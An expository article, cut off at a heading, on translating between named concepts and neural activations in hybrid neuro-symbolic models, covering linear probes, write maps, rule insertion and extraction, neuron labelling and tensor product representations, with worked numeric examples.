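# Two-way translation between symbolic concepts and neural activations in hybrid neuro-symbolic models

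## What two-way translation between symbols and activations requires

A hybrid neuro-symbolic model is a system in which a neural network and an explicit symbolic component exchange information. The network learns from examples and computes with long lists of numbers, while the symbolic component computes with named concepts and written rules. Networks are good at finding patterns in raw data such as images, but the numbers inside them are hard to interpret. People can easily read and correct rules, but a rule about stripes can't be applied to a picture until something detects the stripes. A system that joins the two therefore has to translate the network's numbers into named concepts, and it also has to translate concepts back into numbers if the symbolic component is to influence the network as well as describe it.

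One example combines an image network that receives a photograph and outputs the name of an animal with the rule "a striped horse-like animal is a zebra". Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, composed "zebra" out of "horse" and "stripes" to explain how symbols could get their meaning. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez, in *A neurosymbolic approach to AI alignment*, later tried the rule on a trained image network.

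### Activations and symbols

A neural network consists of simple units, each carrying a number. *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) describes the influence of one unit on another as the first unit's number times the strength, or weight, of the connection between them. In a large class of networks, a unit adds up these influences and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights. The activation of a layer, written h, is the vector of the n numbers the layer produces for a given input. Splitting the image network at one layer gives a lower part f, which turns a photograph x into h = f(x), and an upper part g, which turns h into the output g(h).

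A concept is a property or object that people can name, such as "striped", and a symbol is a mark that refers to a concept. Silver and Mitchell (2023) use nearly the same definitions in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*. Harnad requires more of a symbolic system. Under his eight criteria, explicit rules must manipulate arbitrary tokens purely by their shape, the tokens must combine into longer strings, and the whole system must have a systematic interpretation. A thermostat doesn't meet these criteria because it doesn't contain the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", even though its behavior can be described that way. An image network that outputs "zebra" for every striped horse-like animal may likewise follow the zebra pattern without containing a rule for it. The symbolic component of a hybrid model does contain the rule, in separate parts, so someone can replace "horse-like"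 with "cat-like" and "zebra" with "tiger" to make a new one.

Smolensky calls the processing inside a network subsymbolic. Where a traditional program uses one symbol, a network typically uses a pattern over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. He discusses a model of English past tenses that represents the word "go" as a large pattern over features as fine as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness". So there is no reason to expect a single number in h to represent "striped".

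Hybrid systems differ in how much translation they need. *Effective Integration of Symbolic and Connectionist Approaches through a Hybrid Representation* (Moreno, Civitarese and colleagues, 2019) summarises a division that Melanie Hilario proposed in 1995. In her translational hybrids, networks do all the processing, and symbolic structures pass into and out of them. In her functional hybrids, the symbolic and neural components each have their own processor. The simplest functional hybrid is a chain, which only needs translation from activations to symbols. For example, the network outputs "striped" and "horse-like", and a rule is applied to these to get "zebra". According to *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2021), a survey, most neuro-symbolic methods also translate only once, but in the opposite direction, turning symbolic inputs into vectors and doing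 the rest of the reasoning on vectors.

### The read map and the write map

A read map R is a function from activations to symbols, usually a linear probe. To build one for "striped", a researcher runs photographs with and without stripes through f, records the activations h, and fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that the score w·h + b is positive for the striped photographs and negative for the others. R then returns "striped" whenever the score is positive. A graded version converts the score into a degree of truth between 0 and 1, so that fuzzy logic can combine several probes. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez use their probes this way, as predicates in logical formulas. They note that the probes only interpret activation patterns, so adding them doesn't change the model's behaviour.

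High probe accuracy can mislead, because a flexible enough probe may memorise its training labels. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes the standard check, which Hewitt and Liang introduced for language models in 2019. They give every word type a random label, train the same kind of probe on those labels, and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real task. A large difference suggests that the probe found something in the activations, but the network may not use it. *From Neural Activations to Concepts*, a survey of such methods by Lee, Lanza and Wermter (2023), explains that the probe is trained separately from the network and so may pick up a mere correlation. Two separate probes also can't show whether two properties belong to the same object (the binding problem). For example, a tabby cat beside a brown horse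 sets off both "striped" and "horse-like".

A write map W goes from symbols to activations, and it comes in two forms. One builds a whole activation W(s) from a symbolic description s. Logic Tensor Networks, a framework that trains neural networks with logical formulas, work roughly like this when they assign a vector to each symbol for an object. The other form edits an activation that is already there, W(s, h). The survey by Lee and colleagues describes the most common edit, which moves h a small step along the vector that a linear classifier has found for the concept. With a linear probe one can also work out the smallest edit that brings the score to any chosen value t:

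W(s, h) = h + [(t − w·h − b) / ‖w‖²] w

Substituting this into the probe gives a score of exactly t. A positive t writes "striped" and a negative t writes "not striped".

Some work uses "translation" to mean converting one whole trained model into another. *Taxonomic Networks* (2025) calls two models that allow this a neuro-symbolic pair, and gives naive Bayes and logistic regression as an established example. It notes that conversion in both directions is desirable but may not always be feasible. R and W translate only the state of one network for one input.

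### Three tests

The symbol round trip writes a description as an activation and reads it back, and it succeeds if R(W(s)) = s. W must give different descriptions different activations, and R must be able to distinguish them. This requirement is weak, since the edit above meets it for one concept by algebra alone, regardless of how the network uses h afterwards. With several concepts, writing "striped" also shifts the score for "horse-like" unless the two probe vectors are perpendicular. Solving for both scores at once removes this interference, provided neither vector is a multiple of the other.

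In the activation round trip, an activation h is translated into symbols and back, and the result, W(R(h)), should be close to h. This normally fails in part because there are fewer descriptions than activations. Two yes-or-no concepts allow only four descriptions, so a W that builds whole activations can return only four vectors, while photographs produce far more. A zebra drinking at dusk and a zebra running at noon are both described as "striped, horse-like", so W returns the same vector for both. Using degrees of truth helps only somewhat. With k graded concepts and a smooth W, the reconstructions lie on a surface of at most k dimensions in an n-dimensional activation space, and n is usually far larger than k.

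Smolensky expected something like this on theoretical grounds. He proposed that describing intuitive thinking in terms of concepts will be incomplete, informal or imprecise, and that a complete and exact account exists only at the level of the units. His hypothesis was about people, and he thought a serious empirical assessment was at least a decade away.

A natural language autoencoder has one part that describes a language model's activation in English and another that turns the description back into an activation. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) defines both parts formally, and they amount to a read map and a write map with English as the set of symbols. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) reports that about 60% to 80% of the variance survives the round trip for three of Anthropic's Claude models, so about 20%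 to 40% is lost even with all of English available.

A high reconstruction score does not show that a description is true, because the measure only compares vectors. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tested a variant that receives activations from twelve consecutive positions in a text. Its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens (words or pieces of words) from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary version. A reconstructor given only the last twelve tokens, with no description, scored 0.64 on the same measure, compared with about 0.8 for the full variant. Much of the activation could therefore be reconstructed from the quoted text rather than from a description of the activation, though the paper found little cause for concern in its other evaluations. *Pixel Auto-Encoder* (2026) notes a similar weakness in named concepts, which may carry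 information beyond their intended meanings. For example, a "striped" value of 0.83 where 0.81 would be enough could encode something about the lighting.

Partial failure is harmless if the symbols were never meant to cover the lost part, unless g depends on it. This is a reason to prefer edits, which leave most of h in place. But an edit that does nothing when the symbol already holds passes the activation round trip automatically, so the test is uninformative for such edits.

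The behavioural test writes a symbol into an activation and runs the rest of the network, g, on the result. If the network treats the written symbol as it treats real stripes, writing "striped" into the activation of a plain brown horse should change the output to "zebra". Writing "not striped" into the activation of a zebra should have the opposite effect. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) studies the general method, called causal probing, which uses a probe to remove or alter a property in the representation and then measures the effect on the model's predictions. According to the paper, the method should establish whether the model already uses the property, not whether further training could make it do so.

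### Two numbers that always agree

A tiny case separates reading from writing. Let every animal in the data be horse-like, and let h consist of two numbers, (1,1) for every striped animal and (0,0) for every plain one. The probe looks only at the first number. The upper part of the network looks only at the second, and outputs "zebra" when it is 1. Reading is perfect on all the data. Now start from a plain horse, h = (0,0), and write "striped" in different ways:

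| What the write map sets to 1 | New h | Probe gives | Network outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| first number | (1,0) | striped | not zebra |
| second number | (0,1) | not striped | zebra |
| both numbers | (1,1) | striped | zebra |

Writing the first number passes the symbol round trip but fails the behavioural test. More photographs of the same kind would never expose the problem, because none of them produces (1,0) or (0,1). Any probe of the form w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 fits the data equally well, so accuracy cannot be used to choose among them.

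In the bottom row, setting both numbers passes all three tests, and the activation round trip is exact, even though the probe and the output still depend on different numbers. Passing the behavioural test therefore shows that the write map works, but not that the network relies on the direction the probe reads.

*Probe-Based Interventions for Modifying Agent Behavior* (2022) describes almost this situation, with an image classifier that encodes whether an image shows an animal or a vehicle identically in two neurons. It proposes training the probe with dropout, which hides a random subset of the activation and so forces the probe to use every informative part. In the two-number case, this training favours neither number. If the probe gives each a weight of ½, the smallest edit that raises its score from 0 to 1 moves the activation from (0,0) to (1,1), and the output changes. *When Does Syntax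 Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?* (2022) applies the same remedy to language models, where one activation may encode a sentence's grammatical structure twice and an edit made with an ordinary probe changes only the copy that the probe uses.

Deleting a concept has the same problem as writing one. If a researcher sets the first number to 0 everywhere and the output never changes, the network may still use stripes, because a newly fitted probe would read them from the second number. *Refit the Probe* (2026) reports that in real networks, a refitted probe could still recover a concept after the direction found by the original probe was deleted.

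### What ties a symbol to the world

All three tests compare symbols, activations and outputs with one another. A system might therefore pass them even if its symbol "striped" responds to tall grass, because the zebras in its photographs always stood in tall grass. Reaching right answers through symbols with wrong meanings is called a reasoning shortcut. The tests also leave open what makes "striped" mean striped, a question Harnad named the symbol grounding problem.

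Harnad explains the symbol grounding problem with a dictionary. Someone who tries to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary looks up one string of unknown marks and finds another. This is very hard but possible for someone who can draw on a first language and experience of the world, and impossible for someone learning Chinese as a first language, who has nothing to draw on. Harnad holds that a purely symbolic program is in the latter position, and that its symbols have meaning only for the people who interpret them. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that he aimed this argument only at symbolic AI, whereas John Searle meant his earlier Chinese Room argument to apply to neural networks too. Philosophers still disagree about what a solution would have to achieve. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) compares formulations by Luciano Floridi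 and Luc Steels and offers its own. Harnad allowed that, strictly speaking, the problem concerns models of the mind, so an AI system that does its job with ungrounded symbols doesn't need to solve it.

His solution was a hybrid in which a network learns to detect the features that separate horses from everything they could be confused with, and the name "horse" is attached to the detector's output. "Stripes" gets a detector in the same way. On their own these names are, in his phrase, "an inert taxonomy". Once they combine, "zebra" inherits its grounding from "horse" and "stripes", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one from the description. A linear probe trained on labelled photographs does part of the detector's job. *From Statistical Relational to Neurosymbolic Artificial Intelligence* uses "grounding" differently when describing Logic Tensor Networks. There it means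 the mapping from symbols to their numerical counterparts, which is the direction of W.

Harnad insisted that the only viable route from sense to symbols runs from the ground up. Wagner and d'Avila Garcez describe a chain of external entities, internal representations and symbols, with influence running both ways. Things in the world affect representations and symbols, and symbols affect how we act in the world. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Harnad's claim is about where meaning comes from, and in his own zebra example a description guides later recognition.

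Wagner and d'Avila Garcez cite Silver and Mitchell for the idea that symbols and activations can influence each other. Silver and Mitchell suppose that the brain has one neural code for the word "peach" and another for the fruit, and that each can activate the other. The brain-imaging evidence they review supports identifying concepts from activations much better than it supports using symbols to produce activations. Classifiers can tell from a scan which noun a person is looking at. One model predicted scans for nouns it had not been trained on, well enough to match two new nouns with two new scans 79% of the time, but the predicted scans were only compared with measured ones, not used to produce activity in a brain. Their clearest example of a symbol producing activations is an artificial network for digits, in which a ten-bit code for "two", switched on by itself, produces the network's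 internal pattern for two, just as the spoken word does.

### Four views of where the translation comes from

One approach is for the designer to build the translation into the network. For example, *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-Symbolic Computing* (2022) describes a two-neuron network with hand-picked weights that, from any starting state, ends up alternating between (0,0) and (1,1), the two states that satisfy "A and B are both true or both false". Another view is that ordinary training already produces symbol-like structure in a network that was never taught symbols, and the task is to find it. A more practical approach is to leave a trained network unchanged and train separate translators to read its activations and write to them. The last approach is to introduce symbols during training, so that rules and concept labels help shape the activations.

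## Networks built from rules, and rules extracted from networks

A designer who knows the rules can choose a network's weights so that it follows those rules before any training. Each statement, such as "the animal is striped", gets its own neuron, which has the value 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. Translating a single statement is easy in both directions, because the read map returns the neuron's value and the write map sets it. It is harder to turn rules into connections, and to extract rules after training has changed those connections.

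### From a rule to weights

In logical notation the zebra rule is Zebra ← Striped ∧ HorseLike, where the arrow means "if" and ∧ means "and". A network can implement this rule by connecting the striped neuron and the horse-like neuron to a zebra neuron with a weight of 4 each, and giving the zebra neuron a bias (a fixed number added to its sum) of −6. The sum is 2 if both conditions hold, −2 if only one holds and −6 if neither does. A threshold neuron outputs 1 if its sum is at least zero and 0 otherwise, so the zebra neuron outputs 1 exactly when both conditions hold.

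For any rule of this kind with p plain conditions, each given weight w, the bias is −(p − ½)w. A negated condition gets the weight −w and doesn't count towards p, so "striped, horse-like and not wearing a rug" has weights 4, 4 and −4, and the bias stays at −6. If two rules lead to the same conclusion, such as Exotic ← Zebra and Exotic ← Tiger, a bias of −½w lets either one switch on the Exotic neuron.

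KBANN, a system that Towell and Shavlik described in 1994, builds layered networks from rules in this way, provided the rules aren't circular. It replaces the threshold with the smooth function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z), because gradient training needs a slope and a threshold has none. This makes the translation slightly inexact, since the zebra neuron now outputs σ(2) = 0.88 for a zebra and σ(−2) = 0.12 for a plain horse. The errors can grow from layer to layer. For the plain horse, the exotic neuron in the next layer outputs 0.18. In a long chain of one-condition rules with weight 4, the values for true and false both approach ½. With a weight of 10 they stay near 0.993 and 0.007, but the rules are harder to correct through training, because the slope of σ there is only about 0.007, compared with 0.105 at z = 2, and much less of the training signal passes through each neuron.

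KBANN was introduced without a proof that its networks compute what the rules imply. *A Semantic Framework for Neuro-symbolic Computation* (Odense and d'Avila Garcez, 2022) proves this for the simplified case of threshold neurons and rules without negation.

C-IL2P, which d'Avila Garcez and Zaverucha published in 1999, also handles negation and circular rules. Its input and output neurons stand for statements, and each hidden neuron between them stands for one rule. One pass through the network applies every rule once. Logicians write this step as an operator T_P, which takes a set of true statements and returns the conclusions of all rules whose conditions the set satisfies. The outputs then feed back into the inputs, and the passes repeat until nothing changes. Activations run from −1 to 1. A value above a chosen threshold counts as true, a value below the negative of that threshold counts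 as false, and anything between counts as unknown.

A four-neuron network from Odense and d'Avila Garcez illustrates this settling. Its rules are "C if A", "C if B" and "A is true", and a hidden fourth neuron passes A or B on to C. Suppose the network starts with B and C true, A false and the hidden neuron off. In the first update, A becomes true because its bias forces it on, B becomes false because nothing supports it, and C becomes false because the hidden neuron was off. In the second update, the hidden neuron, now on, makes C true again, and the state no longer changes. The network has reached the answer that a logic program would compute. Some rule sets never settle. For example, "A if not A" flips A at every update. The proof for C-IL2P covers only programs for which T_P reaches a fixed point.

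### What counts as an exact encoding

Designers build such networks in many different ways, so Odense and d'Avila Garcez propose one definition of what it means for a network to encode a set of rules L. An interpretation assigns true or false to every statement, and the models of L, written M_L, are the interpretations in which all of L holds. The definition uses a function i, a read map for whole states, that maps each state of the network to the interpretations it represents. It then takes the states that the network keeps returning to or approaching in the long run and combines their interpretations, usually by union or intersection, into a set M_N.

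The network is a neural model of L if M_N is not empty and M_N ⊆ M_L. A neural model of L is a semantic encoding of L if, for every other set of statements L′, L implies L′ exactly when M_N ⊆ M_L′. The first condition rules out false conclusions about L itself, and the second makes the network exactly as informative as L.

Their two-neuron network for "A and B, or neither" satisfies both. Each neuron has a bias of 2, a connection of −1 to itself and a connection of −1.5 to the other neuron. The sum at A is therefore 2 − A − 1.5B, and the sum at B is 2 − B − 1.5A. Working through the four states confirms that the parameters do what the paper claims:

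| State (A, B) | Sum at A | Sum at B | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 2 | 2 | (1,1) |
| (0,1) | 0.5 | 1 | (1,1) |
| (1,0) | 1 | 0.5 | (1,1) |
| (1,1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | (0,0) |

The two states in the resulting loop, (1,1) and (0,0), are exactly the rule's models. A network with a bias of 1 at each neuron and no connections would go to (1,1) and stay there. It would be a neural model of the same rule but not a semantic encoding, because it would support the conclusion "A is true", which the rule doesn't imply.

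The definition is meaningful only if i is suitably restricted. If i may be arbitrary, a network with a single resting state encodes any consistent set of rules, because i can be defined so that the state stands for all the models of those rules. Odense and d'Avila Garcez compare this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam's argument that every physical system implements every automaton if the mapping between them is free enough. The usual restriction, one neuron per statement, excludes arbitrary mappings, but a rule about an unlimited number of objects generates an unlimited number of statements, and no finite network has a neuron for each.

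A looser restriction lets some neurons identify the object while others represent truth values. In one of their examples, two neurons identify one of four objects by the patterns (1,1), (1,0), (0,1) and (0,0), and two more represent whether each of two properties is true of that object. With weights of 1 and a bias of −0.5, both properties come out true for the first three objects and false for the fourth, as the rules require. Neither of the identifying neurons represents an object by itself, so exactness doesn't require each symbol to have its own neuron.

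An exact description of a network can still be of little use to people. Odense and d'Avila Garcez use a theorem by Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) to show that transformers, the networks behind current language models, are semantic encodings of formulas in a logic that can express "for more than half of the positions". The interpretations in that result are strings of tokens, so the formulas describe which token is at which position and contain nothing that corresponds to a concept such as "striped".

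A rule-built network with one neuron per statement easily passes all three tests from the previous section. Setting the striped neuron to 1 and reading it back returns "striped". For the neurons that stand for statements, reading a state of zeros and ones and writing it back restores the same state. The network passes the behavioural test because the zebra neuron takes its input from the same neuron that the write map sets. However, someone has to know the rules beforehand and supply "striped" and "horse-like" as inputs.

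### Getting rules back out

Training changes the weights, so the original rules may no longer describe the network. Rule extraction tries to find the rules that do. Besold, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues (2017) write in *Neural-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning* that extraction provides explanations and helps people maintain a system and transfer what it has learned. They caution that the general results on the equivalence of networks and logic mostly prove only that a symbolic counterpart exists, without giving a method for finding it.

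The proof for KBANN works in both directions, so every layered threshold network with positive weights corresponds to some set of rules without negation. In a small network, these rules can be extracted by listing, for each neuron, the smallest sets of inputs that bring its sum to zero or more. If training had changed the weights of the zebra neuron to 5 for "striped", 2 for "horse-like" and 3 for a new input, "tall grass", with the bias still at −6, the smallest sufficient sets would be {striped, horse-like} and {striped, tall grass}. Under the second rule, a tabby cat in tall grass would count as a zebra, a fault that someone looking only at the network's answers could miss.

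The difficulty is length. Suppose a neuron has ten inputs of weight 1 and a bias of −4.5, so that it fires when any five or more inputs are on. Written as ordinary rules this takes 252 of them, one for every choice of five inputs. With twenty inputs and a threshold of ten, it takes 184,756. Shorter sets of rules give up some fidelity, meaning the share of inputs for which the rules and the network give the same output. One way to shorten the description of the ten-input neuron is to ignore some inputs and take a majority vote among the rest. Counting over all 1,024 combinations of inputs gives:

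| Extracted description | Number of rules | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|
| any 2 of 3 inputs | 3 | 69% |
| any 3 of 5 inputs | 10 | 75% |
| any 4 of 7 inputs | 35 | 81% |
| any 5 of 9 inputs | 126 | 88% |
| any 5 of all 10 inputs | 252 | 100% |

Always answering "on" would match the neuron 62% of the time, so three rules gain only seven percentage points. The neuron can be described exactly in one line in a language that includes the phrase "at least 5 of these 10". Whether an exact extraction is readable therefore depends partly on the logic used to write it. It also depends on how similar the weights are in size, and ordinary training does not push a network towards a few dominant weights.

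This is worse in deep networks, where a neuron's inputs are other hidden neurons. Those neurons have to be replaced by their own rules until the rules refer only to pixels, and each replacement can multiply the number of rules. Even then, a rule about a single pixel would explain nothing. Mileo (2023), in *Towards a Neuro-Symbolic Cycle for Human-centered Explainability*, notes that extraction methods for deep networks mainly focus on specific layers to reduce complexity, or produce approximate rules.

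Another option is to give an image network a shape that makes extraction possible. *Taxonomic Networks* does this for its neuro-symbolic pair, in which both partners sort images down a tree of categories. The symbolic partner stores a typical image for each category, as the mean and variance of each pixel. The neural partner stores only a weight vector and a bias at each fork, which decide between left and right. For a single feature x, with means μ_L and μ_R for the two branches and a shared variance v, the translation into the network is

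W = (μ_L − μ_R) / v and b = ln(p_L / p_R) + (μ_R² − μ_L²) / (2v),

where p_L and p_R are the shares of examples that go left and right. Equal shares, means of 3 and 1 and a variance of 1 give W = 2 and b = −4. But means of 4 and 0 with a variance of 2 give the same W and b. The network keeps the border between the categories and loses the typical members, so infinitely many symbolic models correspond to it. To choose one, the method runs the data through the network and picks the means that lie closest to the averages of the images at each node while keeping the same border. The way back to symbols therefore needs the data as well as the weights.

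The network's shape also limits what it can learn. Trained separately on three sets of small images, the symbolic and neural partners reached accuracies of 96.4% and 96.3% respectively on handwritten digits, 84.0% and 86.7% on clothing, and 33.7% and 38.0% on CIFAR-10, a set of colour photographs in ten classes. The CIFAR-10 results beat the 10% expected from guessing, but ordinary image networks do far better, so few people would choose networks that allow this two-way translation for use on photographs.

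### Naming the neurons of an image network

Researchers can try to name the hidden neurons in an ordinary image network. A group at Kansas State University does this with Concept Induction, which searches a hierarchy of concepts for a logical expression that fits a set of positive examples and excludes a set of negative ones. In *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations*, Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2026) trained a standard image network, ResNet50V2, on 6,187 photographs to recognise ten kinds of scene, such as kitchens, streets and highways. It reached about 86% accuracy on validation images. They then tried to name the 64 neurons in a layer near the output.

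For each neuron, the positive examples were photographs that drove it to at least 80% of its highest activation, and the negative examples were those that drove it to 20% or less. People had already listed the objects in these photographs, and the group matched the object names to a hierarchy of about two million classes derived from Wikipedia. For neuron 1, the best expression was "crosswalk". To check each label, the group searched Google Images for it and collected new pictures. They counted the label as confirmed if at least 80% of the new pictures activated the neuron, regardless of how often it responded to other pictures.

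Fourteen neurons never responded to any image. Of the other 50, 20 had labels that passed. On a further batch of pictures that the group had set aside, 19 of these 20 neurons responded significantly more strongly to their own label than to other labels (p < 0.05). The exception was "building". The individual results vary a great deal:

| Neuron and label | Fit to the original photographs (maximum 1) | New pictures of the label that activate it | Other new pictures that activate it |
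|---|---|---|---|
| 41, open fireplace and coffee table | 0.992 | 88.5% | 16.4% |
| 1, crosswalk | 0.994 | 88.7% | 28.9% |
| 43, central reservation | 0.986 | 95.5% | 85.0% |
| 60, paper towels and jar | 0.999 | 0.0% | 1.2% |

Neuron 60 had a nearly perfect fit to the original photographs, but none of the new pictures of its label activated it. The score is the number of positive examples that the expression fits plus the number of negative examples that it excludes, divided by the total number of examples. When most examples are negative, an expression that fits almost nothing scores close to 1, which may partly explain the result. Neuron 43 passed the test, but it also responds to 85% of everything else, so its activation is very weak evidence that a picture contains a central reservation.

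Stricter thresholds and groups of neurons reduce responses to pictures without the label. Only 19.7% of such pictures push neuron 43 above 40% of its highest activation. Neurons 0 and 63 are both labeled "building". Neuron 0 alone responds to 72% of pictures without that label, while both neurons respond together to 43%, but requiring both misses some buildings. This fits Smolensky's account of patterns that share units. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes how a network packs more features into a layer than it has neurons, so that a single neuron responds to several unrelated things. A correct label on one neuron can therefore leave out most of what the neuron does.

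Dalal and colleagues also gave the object lists to GPT-4, a language model, and asked it for labels. GPT-4 produced confirmed labels for 27 neurons, compared with 20 for Concept Induction and 8 for CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses a model trained on images and text. Many of GPT-4's labels, such as "kitchen", "bedroom" and "living room", are among the ten scene types that the network learned to output. Broad labels like these pass the test more easily, but they add little to what the network's output already shows. Concept Induction has the advantage of working by explicit logical steps, so anyone can trace how it arrived at a label.

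Every measurement in the pipeline is a form of reading, since it starts from a picture and records which neurons respond. None of the steps is a behavioural test, so the upper part of the network might ignore the labelled neurons. The measurements do suggest a write map that someone could test. Neuron 1 had a median activation of 4.13 on held-out pictures of crosswalks and 0 on other pictures, so setting it to 4.13 for a photograph of a kitchen would be an attempt to write "crosswalk". If the neuron also responds to other road features, as the group suspects from the pictures that activate it by mistake, the edit would write those too.

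### The cycle, and what training does to exactness

Insertion and extraction are both steps in what Besold and colleagues call the cycle of neural-symbolic integration. The steps are to translate background knowledge into the network, train it on examples, run it to draw conclusions, and extract symbolic knowledge from the result. Someone can then correct the extracted rules and insert them again.

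The whole cycle can be worked through by hand for the zebra neuron. The inserted rule gives it weights of 4 for "striped" and "horse-like" and a bias of −6, and a new input for "wearing a rug" starts with a weight of 0. The neuron is then trained on two photographs, first a horse in a striped rug and then a real zebra, with a learning rate of 0.5 and the usual loss for yes-or-no answers. At first it classifies both as zebras, with a sum of 2. After three rounds, the weights are about 3.6, 3.6 and −1.04, and the bias is −6.4. The sum is now 0.80 for the zebra and −0.24 for the horse in the rug. Listing the cases in which the sum is at least zero gives a new rule, Zebra ← Striped ∧ HorseLike ∧ ¬Rug, where ¬ means "not". Training has corrected the inserted rule, and the extracted rule is exact if one treats the neuron as a threshold neuron.

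Without an input for rugs, the neuron can't represent the exception. Further training then moves its output for striped, horse-like examples towards the share of real zebras among them. If nine out of ten are zebras, the output approaches 0.9, and extraction still returns the old rule, which doesn't mention the one exception in ten. If rugs outnumber zebras, the output falls below ½ and the rule disappears. So training can preserve an inserted rule or overturn it, depending on how often the data contradict it.

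Odense and d'Avila Garcez describe the same trade-off in general terms. A network with rules built into its weights starts as a neural model of those rules and moves away from them as it trains on data that contradict them. A network trained with a penalty for breaking the rules, such as a Logic Tensor Network, starts far from the rules and moves closer. They suggest choosing between the two based on how much one trusts the rules, but they don't test either approach experimentally. A third option is to design the architecture so that the network obeys the rules exactly whatever its weights, but then training can't correct a mistaken rule.

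Researchers can measure how exactly a network still follows its rules after training. One measure in the same framework is the probability that the network's outputs satisfy the rules, which equals 1 only if the network is still a neural model. In the paper's example, exactly one of two output neurons should be on, but both are on with probability 0.16 and both are off with probability 0.21. The paper gives the result as 0.37, the sum of these, but that is the probability of breaking the rule. The measure as defined is 0.63.

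Mileo proposes a longer cycle that starts with a network already trained on data such as medical images. The cycle would extract knowledge from the network, check it against expert knowledge and common sense, generate explanations, collect corrections, and inject some of the result into a new, untrained network. It is still a plan. One aim is to move between the two forms "without losing information in the conversion", which the tree networks fail to do even in their much simpler setting. Mileo also argues that injecting rules in common ways, such as through vector embeddings or the training loss, loses the structure of the knowledge, and that the links from rules to concepts and from concepts to individual units should stay explicit.

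Those links are fragile in a network with hidden layers. Suppose a network starts with rules for zebra, tiger and "exotic", and is trained only on whether each animal is exotic. The zebra neuron can begin to respond to tigers as well without increasing the training loss, because tigers are exotic too. If "striped" and "cat-like" are still reliable inputs, extraction will produce the rule Zebra ← Striped ∧ CatLike, and a reader can see that the name "zebra" no longer fits. But if those inputs are themselves hidden neurons, computed from pixels, their meanings can also change during training, and the extracted rules may look sensible even though none of their names is right.

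## Symbolic structure found inside ordinary trained networks

Most neural networks start from random weights and learn from examples, without built-in rules or a neuron reserved for a concept such as "striped". Paul Smolensky, Thomas McCoy and their co-workers argue that such networks still come to encode symbolic structure when a task requires it. If they are right, ordinary training already produces a translation between symbols and activations, and researchers only have to find it.

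Their argument continues a dispute from 1988, when the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn attacked the idea that neural networks could explain thought. They pointed out that thinking is systematic. Anyone who can understand "cats chase dogs" can also understand "dogs chase cats", which is easy to explain if the mind is a symbolic system that builds both sentences from the same words by the same rules. Fodor and Pylyshyn held that a network could be systematic in this way only by implementing a symbol system, and would then be only the hardware that the symbols run on. Others, including David Rumelhart and James McClelland, expected networks to make symbols unnecessary in theories of the mind. Language models might seem to prove Rumelhart and McClelland right, since these models handle language and code without any explicit symbols inside.

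### Why adding up concepts is not enough

Much research on activations assumes the linear representation hypothesis. Zhang and McCoy (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, write one version of it as h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ, where h is an activation and each c is the vector for one concept present in the input. This would explain why a linear probe can find a concept in h and why adding a vector to h can introduce one.

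But a sum ignores order. If "cats" is (1,0) and "dogs" is (0,1), then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both get the code (1,1), leaving out "chase", which contributes the same to both. The code doesn't show which animal is doing the chasing. This is the same binding problem that arose for the two probes that couldn't tell a tabby cat beside a brown horse from a zebra.

One solution is to give every combination of word and role its own vector, such as one for "cats as subject" and another for "cats as object". For lists of five words drawn from 300 nouns, this takes 1,500 vectors, and the vector for "lion" in third place is unrelated to the vector for "lion" in fourth place. Zhang and McCoy think the number would be impractically large for a whole language.

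### Binding a word to its position

Smolensky's solution, the tensor product representation, has separate vectors for the elements of a structure, called fillers, and for their positions, called roles. The tensor product, written ⊗, multiplies every number in the filler by every number in the role. The results form a matrix with one row for each number in the filler and one column for each number in the role. Adding the matrices for all the pairs gives the code for the whole structure. If "subject" is (1,0) and "object" is (0,1), the two sentences now get different codes:

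| Sentence | Products, row by row | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| cats chase dogs | cats ⊗ subject = (1,0), (0,0); dogs ⊗ object = (0,0), (0,1) | (1,0), (0,1) |
| dogs chase cats | dogs ⊗ subject = (0,0), (1,0); cats ⊗ object = (0,1), (0,0) | (0,1), (1,0) |

Unbinding recovers the filler of a given role by multiplying the matrix by a vector u whose dot product is 1 with that role's vector and 0 with every other role's vector. For "subject", u = (1,0), which picks out the first column. The result is (1,0), or "cats", for the first sentence and (0,1), or "dogs", for the second.

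The unbinding vector equals the role vector here only because the two roles are perpendicular. If "object" were (1,1) instead, the code for "cats chase dogs" would have the rows (1,0) and (1,1), and multiplying it by "subject" would give (1,1), a mixture of both animals. The correct unbinding vector for "subject" would then be u = (1,−1), which returns "cats" because its dot product is 1 with (1,0) and 0 with (1,1). Such vectors exist for all roles exactly when the roles are linearly independent, meaning that none is a weighted sum of the others, so each role vector needs at least as many numbers as there are roles. If "subject" and "object" had the same vector, the code would again record only which words are present.

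A real network has no reason to arrange its numbers this neatly. McCoy and Smolensky therefore look for a transformed version,

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b,

where f and r are the filler and role vectors, W is now a matrix of learned weights that acts on the entries of the sum written out as one long vector, and b is a vector of constants. W allows the result to have any length and mixes the entries, so that a single neuron usually means nothing on its own. Other codes that bind by multiplying and combine by adding, such as holographic vectors, are special cases of the same formula.

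### Fitting the formula to a network

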